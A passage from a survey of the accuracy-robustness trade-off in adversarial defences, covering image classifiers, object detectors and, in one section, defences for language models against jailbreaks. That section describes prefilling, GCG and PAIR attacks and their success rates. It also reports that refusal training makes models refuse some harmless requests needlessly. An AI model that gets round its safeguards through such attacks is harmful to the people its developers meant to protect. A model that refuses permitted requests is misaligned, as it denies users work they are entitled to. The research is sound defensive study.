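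The best results are now well above the 2019 figures. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, which is stronger than the PGD attack in the TRADES tests. One of its 2023 entries, a network trained with 50 million extra synthetic images, has 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Larger networks account for only part of the progress. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a WRN-28-10, which has the same width as the TRADES network but fewer layers, with 93.69% clean accuracy and 63.89% robust accuracy.

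Robust models can still be less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares them with an ordinary reference model that has 99.44% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its robust models for $\ell_\infty$ attacks have clean accuracies between 82% and 94%, but some robust models for $\ell_2$ attacks with a budget of 0.5 match the reference model's accuracy.

### Whether the loss is inevitable

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that standard image tasks do not force a choice between accuracy and robustness. They measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class. On CIFAR-10, the smallest such distance between training images was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual budget of 0.031. On SVHN it was 0.094, three times the budget, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images. An attacker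 with the usual budget therefore cannot turn any image in these datasets into an image from another class.

They then prove that a smooth and accurate classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and let $\mathcal X_i$ be the set of all possible inputs of class $i$. Define

$$f_i(x)=\frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal X_i)$$

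and choose the class with the smallest $f_i$. An input of class $y$ is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from any other. After a change shorter than $r$, it is less than $r$ from its own class and still more than $r$ from the rest, so the answer stays correct. No $f_i$ has a slope steeper than $1/r$. For the CIFAR-10 images, $r$ could be about 0.1, more than three times the usual budget.

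Tsipras and colleagues' task does not meet this condition. Its strong feature is sometimes wrong, and its weak features follow normal distributions that overlap, so inputs of different classes can lie arbitrarily close together. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification comes from current training methods.

The proof doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the classifier needs to know every possible image of each class, including those nobody has photographed. With a finite training set, a new picture of a dog may well lie closer to a training picture of a cat than to any of the training dogs, even though every cat is at least 0.2 from every dog. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how many examples a network needs to learn such a classifier. Tsipras and colleagues had also allowed that a perfect classifier might exist for a given dataset. They argued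 that the most accurate models might still rely on fragile features, and would lose accuracy if training removed those features.

Comparing training and test images gives better evidence for the role of training methods. Yang and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of its training images correctly without an attack and 93.5% under PGD. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. The architecture could therefore represent a solution that was both accurate and robust on the training images, but the network generalised poorly to new ones. An ordinary network's clean accuracy was only 6 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 16 points for the adversarially trained one.

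Dropout narrowed these gaps. On SVHN, adding it to TRADES with $\beta=3$ raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout had 96.7% clean accuracy and 1.5% robust accuracy, so dropout helped robustness only alongside a method that already provided some. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the clean accuracy of the same version of TRADES from 85.6% to 86.4%, still more than 7 points below ordinary training. At least part of the drop in accuracy therefore came from poor generalisation, which dropout could reduce. These experiments don't show whether better training could eliminate the drop entirely.

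### Smoothness and model size

A network may also need to be larger to fit its data smoothly. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a result of this kind in 2021, which they called a universal law of robustness. Consider $n$ training examples with $d$ input values each, and suppose the labels contain some noise. If a model with $p$ parameters fits the training labels more closely than the noise would allow on new data, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order of

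$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

About $n$ parameters can be enough to fit $n$ training examples of $d$ values each, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, $nd$ is about 154 million. The TRADES network had about 46 million parameters. The comparison is rough because the theorem leaves out constant factors and natural images probably vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways.

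The result assumes isoperimetry, a condition under which any smooth function of the data rarely strays far from its average. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, describe an extension to arbitrary data in which the lower limit grows only as $n^{1/d}$. That factor is 1.004 for CIFAR-10, so without an assumption about the data, the limit is almost uninformative for large images. They also show that a smooth model that fits noisy training labels too closely can have a low robust loss on the training data and a higher one on new data.

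von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, extend the law to classifiers, whose output is a label. For these, the Lipschitz constant of the underlying scores is a poor measure, since rescaling the scores changes it but not the classifier's answers. They use class stability $S$ instead, which is the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. Suppose a classifier's training error is lower by $\tau$ than the best error that any classifier in its family achieves on the whole population. In high dimensions, with high probability,

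$$S<\frac{3K}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{c\,p}{nd}},$$

where $K$ is a constant, $c$ comes from the isoperimetry condition, and $p$, the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the family, plays the part of the number of parameters. With $p\approx n$, the limit on $S$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$, so a classifier that fits its training data this closely must have a boundary near typical inputs. Keeping the boundary at a fixed distance requires $p\approx nd$.

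This version also covers networks whose weights can take only a few values, and standard transformers, which have no finite Lipschitz constant. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, von Berg and colleagues found that stability rose with network width and followed test accuracy. However, class stability is an average, so a classifier with a high value could still have many inputs very close to its boundary. A large network may also not be robust, because the theorem gives only the minimum size needed for smooth fitting, and ordinary training may not find the smooth solution.

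Experimental results fit the idea that robust networks need more capacity. Yang and colleagues trained two convolutional networks of different sizes on MNIST, using TRADES with $\beta=6$. The smaller network's clean accuracy fell from 99.20% to 97.54%, while the larger one's rose from 99.51% to 99.59%. The larger network was also more robust, at 98.7% compared with 93.7%. For CIFAR-10, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a WideResNet-94-16 in first place on RobustBench. This network has nearly three times as many layers as the TRADES network for CIFAR-10 and is 1.6 times as wide.

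### Measured costs on images

The cheapest way to limit a network's slope is to test it with random noise. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, add Gaussian noise to each training image $x_i$ to get a neighbour $x_i'$. If $\phi(x)$ is the network's internal representation of $x$, their penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_i\max\Big(0,\;\|\phi(x_i)-\phi(x_i')\|_2^2-L^2\|x_i-x_i'\|_2^2\Big).$$

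The penalty is zero when the network stretches the distance between the two images by at most a factor of $L$, set to 0.032. Unlike a Lipschitz limit built into each layer, the penalty gives no guarantee for directions the noise did not sample.

The table gives the change in clean accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training of the same network. For the last column, Yang and colleagues used Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet classes, and Khan and colleagues used small versions of Imagenette photographs. The MNIST figures from Yang and colleagues are for their smaller network.

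| Source | Method and strength | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Input-gradient penalty | +0.09 | −13.07 | −4.96 |
| Yang and colleagues | Local linearity | +0.23 | −2.37 | −0.03 |
| Yang and colleagues | Adversarial training | +0.11 | −10.30 | −3.14 |
| Yang and colleagues | TRADES, β = 1 | +0.06 | −8.85 | −1.20 |
| Yang and colleagues | TRADES, β = 6 | −1.66 | −9.35 | −4.55 |
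| Khan and colleagues | Noise-based Lipschitz penalty, λ = 10 | +0.12 | −2.66 | −8.01 |

A small loss of clean accuracy can mean that the method did little. On CIFAR-10, local linearity regularisation reduced clean accuracy by only 2.4 points in these tests, but the network had just 22% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, compared with 44% for adversarial training and 49% for TRADES with $\beta=6$. The input-gradient penalty did worst, with a 13-point loss of clean accuracy and a robust accuracy of 21%.

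The results depend heavily on tuning, though. Finlay and Oberman's own gradient-penalised network lost only 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and kept 41% accuracy at about the same budget. Yang and colleagues say they did not try to get the best performance from each method, so the table is a poor guide to which is best.

Khan and colleagues also varied the penalty weight $\lambda$. They measured these clean accuracies separately, so the row for $\lambda=10$ differs slightly from the results above:

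| λ | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% | 78.1% | 76.4% |
| 10 | 98.3% | 75.5% | 66.5% |
| 20 | 98.1% | 73.6% | 56.1% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 67.0% | 30.7% |

Raising the penalty weight from 1 to 100 lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on MNIST and 46 points on Imagenette. Part of the difference comes from the training schedule. Every network trained for 50 passes through its data, but Imagenette supplied only 9,469 images, and the penalised network learned more slowly. Longer training might recover some of the lost accuracy.

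On MNIST, the penalty considerably improved robustness with no loss of accuracy. Khan and colleagues combined the penalised network with a prototype classifier, which gives an input the label of the most similar of a few learned examples. This model kept about 53% accuracy under PGD at $\varepsilon=0.2$, where all the unpenalised models were close to zero. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered the prototype model's clean accuracy by 2.7 points, and the average change needed to fool it under the Carlini–Wagner attack stayed at an $\ell_2$ length of 0.194. Even at $\lambda=10$, 95% of the sampled CIFAR-10 pairs exceeded the chosen limit. Khan and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, and they used only white-box attacks, so their results do not show how the penalty affects transfer.

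Performance losses also vary widely in object detection, where a network must find objects as well as name them. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) rebuilt SSD, a standard detector, from layers with a Lipschitz constant of about 1, but left the part that adjusts each bounding box's position unconstrained. They measured performance by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds and correctly labels more objects with fewer false alarms. The attacks in this table aim to disrupt the boxes' positions, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3 on Pascal VOC and 1 on the other two datasets.

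| Dataset | SSD, clean | LipSSD, clean | SSD, attacked | LipSSD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, 20 kinds of object | 78.7 | 56.6 | 2.6 | 33.2 |
| KITTI, cars, cyclists and pedestrians | 79.8 | 76.8 | 27.5 | 70.4 |
| LARD, airport runways | 95.1 | 94.8 | 1.6 | 20.3 |

LipSSD scored 22 points lower than SSD on Pascal VOC, 3 points lower on KITTI and almost the same on LARD. Tasks with fewer kinds of object may need less of the fine detail that a Lipschitz limit suppresses. The constrained layers also can't start from standard pretrained weights, which may account for some of the loss. A looser version, which multiplies the layers' outputs by a scaling factor, scored 65.1 on unaltered Pascal VOC images but 16.4 under the same attack. LipSSD took about twice as long to train as SSD but takes no longer to run.

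Training choices also affected the accuracy of object detectors. An adversarially trained SSD with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a layer's outputs during training, scored 46.6 on unaltered Pascal VOC images. A version without batch normalisation scored 64.1 and was also more robust.

### Language models

Robustness training can make a language model lose knowledge, get worse at conversation and refuse requests needlessly. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured all three effects in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, where they tested defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce harmful text its developers trained it to refuse.

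Both of the methods they combined alter the numbers inside the model during training, instead of the words of the prompt. Continuous, or embedding-space, adversarial training alters the word embeddings. Latent adversarial training alters the activations at later layers. In the latent version, each training step works as follows:

1. The program takes a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal.
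2. It uses PGD to find changes to the activations for the request, within an $\ell_2$ budget at each of four layers, that make the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely.
3. It holds those changes in place and trains the model to refuse.

To protect the model's other abilities, they also trained it on harmless conversations. For Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model, they used a KL divergence to penalise any departure from the original model's predictions on those conversations. The table gives results for general performance and two kinds of attack. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and MT-Bench scores the quality of replies. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. GCG uses gradients to search for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to the prompt.

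| Llama 3 8B | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered | Prefilling success | GCG success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.8% | 0.839 | 100% | 48.8% | 19.7% |
| Refusal training only | 63.9% | 0.836 | 100% | 13.5% | 3.9% |
| With embedding and latent training | 61.3% | 0.829 | 99.8% | 6.8% | 0.9% |

The adversarial part of the training lowered the MMLU score by about 2.6 points and hardly changed the other two measures. Refusal training alone provided most of the protection against these two attacks without lowering the MMLU score. It did not help against PAIR, an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request. PAIR's success rate was 8.9% against the original model, 14.3% after refusal training and 3.3% with the adversarial methods added.

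Needless refusals were more common with the older Llama 2 7B. The original model answered 97.6% of harmless requests, compared with 93.6% after refusal training, 94.4% with embedding-space training added, and 96.2% with both embedding-space and latent training. The results varied by about 2 to 3 points between training runs, so the ranking of the three trained versions is uncertain. Embedding-space training also lowered the model's MMLU score from 46.4% to 44.8%.

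These requests were a fairly demanding test because GPT-4 had written them to resemble the harmful ones in style. But Sheshadri and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they would have missed answers that were vague or left out useful details. Both models are also small and far less capable than current ones, in which the side effects could be different.

### When a small penalty helps

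Regularisation can raise clean accuracy when data are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on small training sets, most clearly on MNIST. With more examples, the benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training reduced accuracy.

Their artificial task suggests that the effect of suppressing weak features depends on the amount of training data. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a true average agreement with the label of $\eta=0.03$, and a classifier weights each one by its average agreement in the training data. With 100 training examples, that average has a random error of about 0.1, three times the true value. A classifier that uses only the weak features would then be about 81% accurate, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone. With 10,000 examples, it would be 99.8% accurate. A penalty that suppresses the weak features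 therefore removes mostly noise when there are 100 examples, but valuable information when there are 10,000.

The same reasoning may explain why virtual adversarial training helped more on the task with fewer examples when used to fine-tune language models. The networks in the MNIST comparisons also gained slightly from most of the methods, although MNIST has 60,000 training images. MNIST's classes are so far apart compared with the attack budgets that a network can be insensitive to small changes and still tell the digits apart.

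On harder images, any gain in accuracy probably requires a light penalty. With $\lambda=1$, Khan and colleagues measured 76.4% accuracy on Imagenette, compared with 73.2% for an ordinary network with a linear classifier. The two figures come from separate measurements, and the ordinary network's accuracy varied by about 2 points between splits of the data, so the gain may not be real. The looser version of LipSSD scored 0.2 points higher than SSD on KITTI and 0.3 points higher on LARD, and it also resisted attacks better.

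A defender can limit the loss of accuracy by choosing the penalty strength on held-out data. Ross and Doshi-Velez did this by rejecting any penalty that left a network less than 97% as accurate as before. The TRADES results on CIFAR-10 suggest that a strict limit would also sacrifice much of the robustness. The weakest setting kept 91.3% accuracy on clean images but only 26.5% under a white-box attack.
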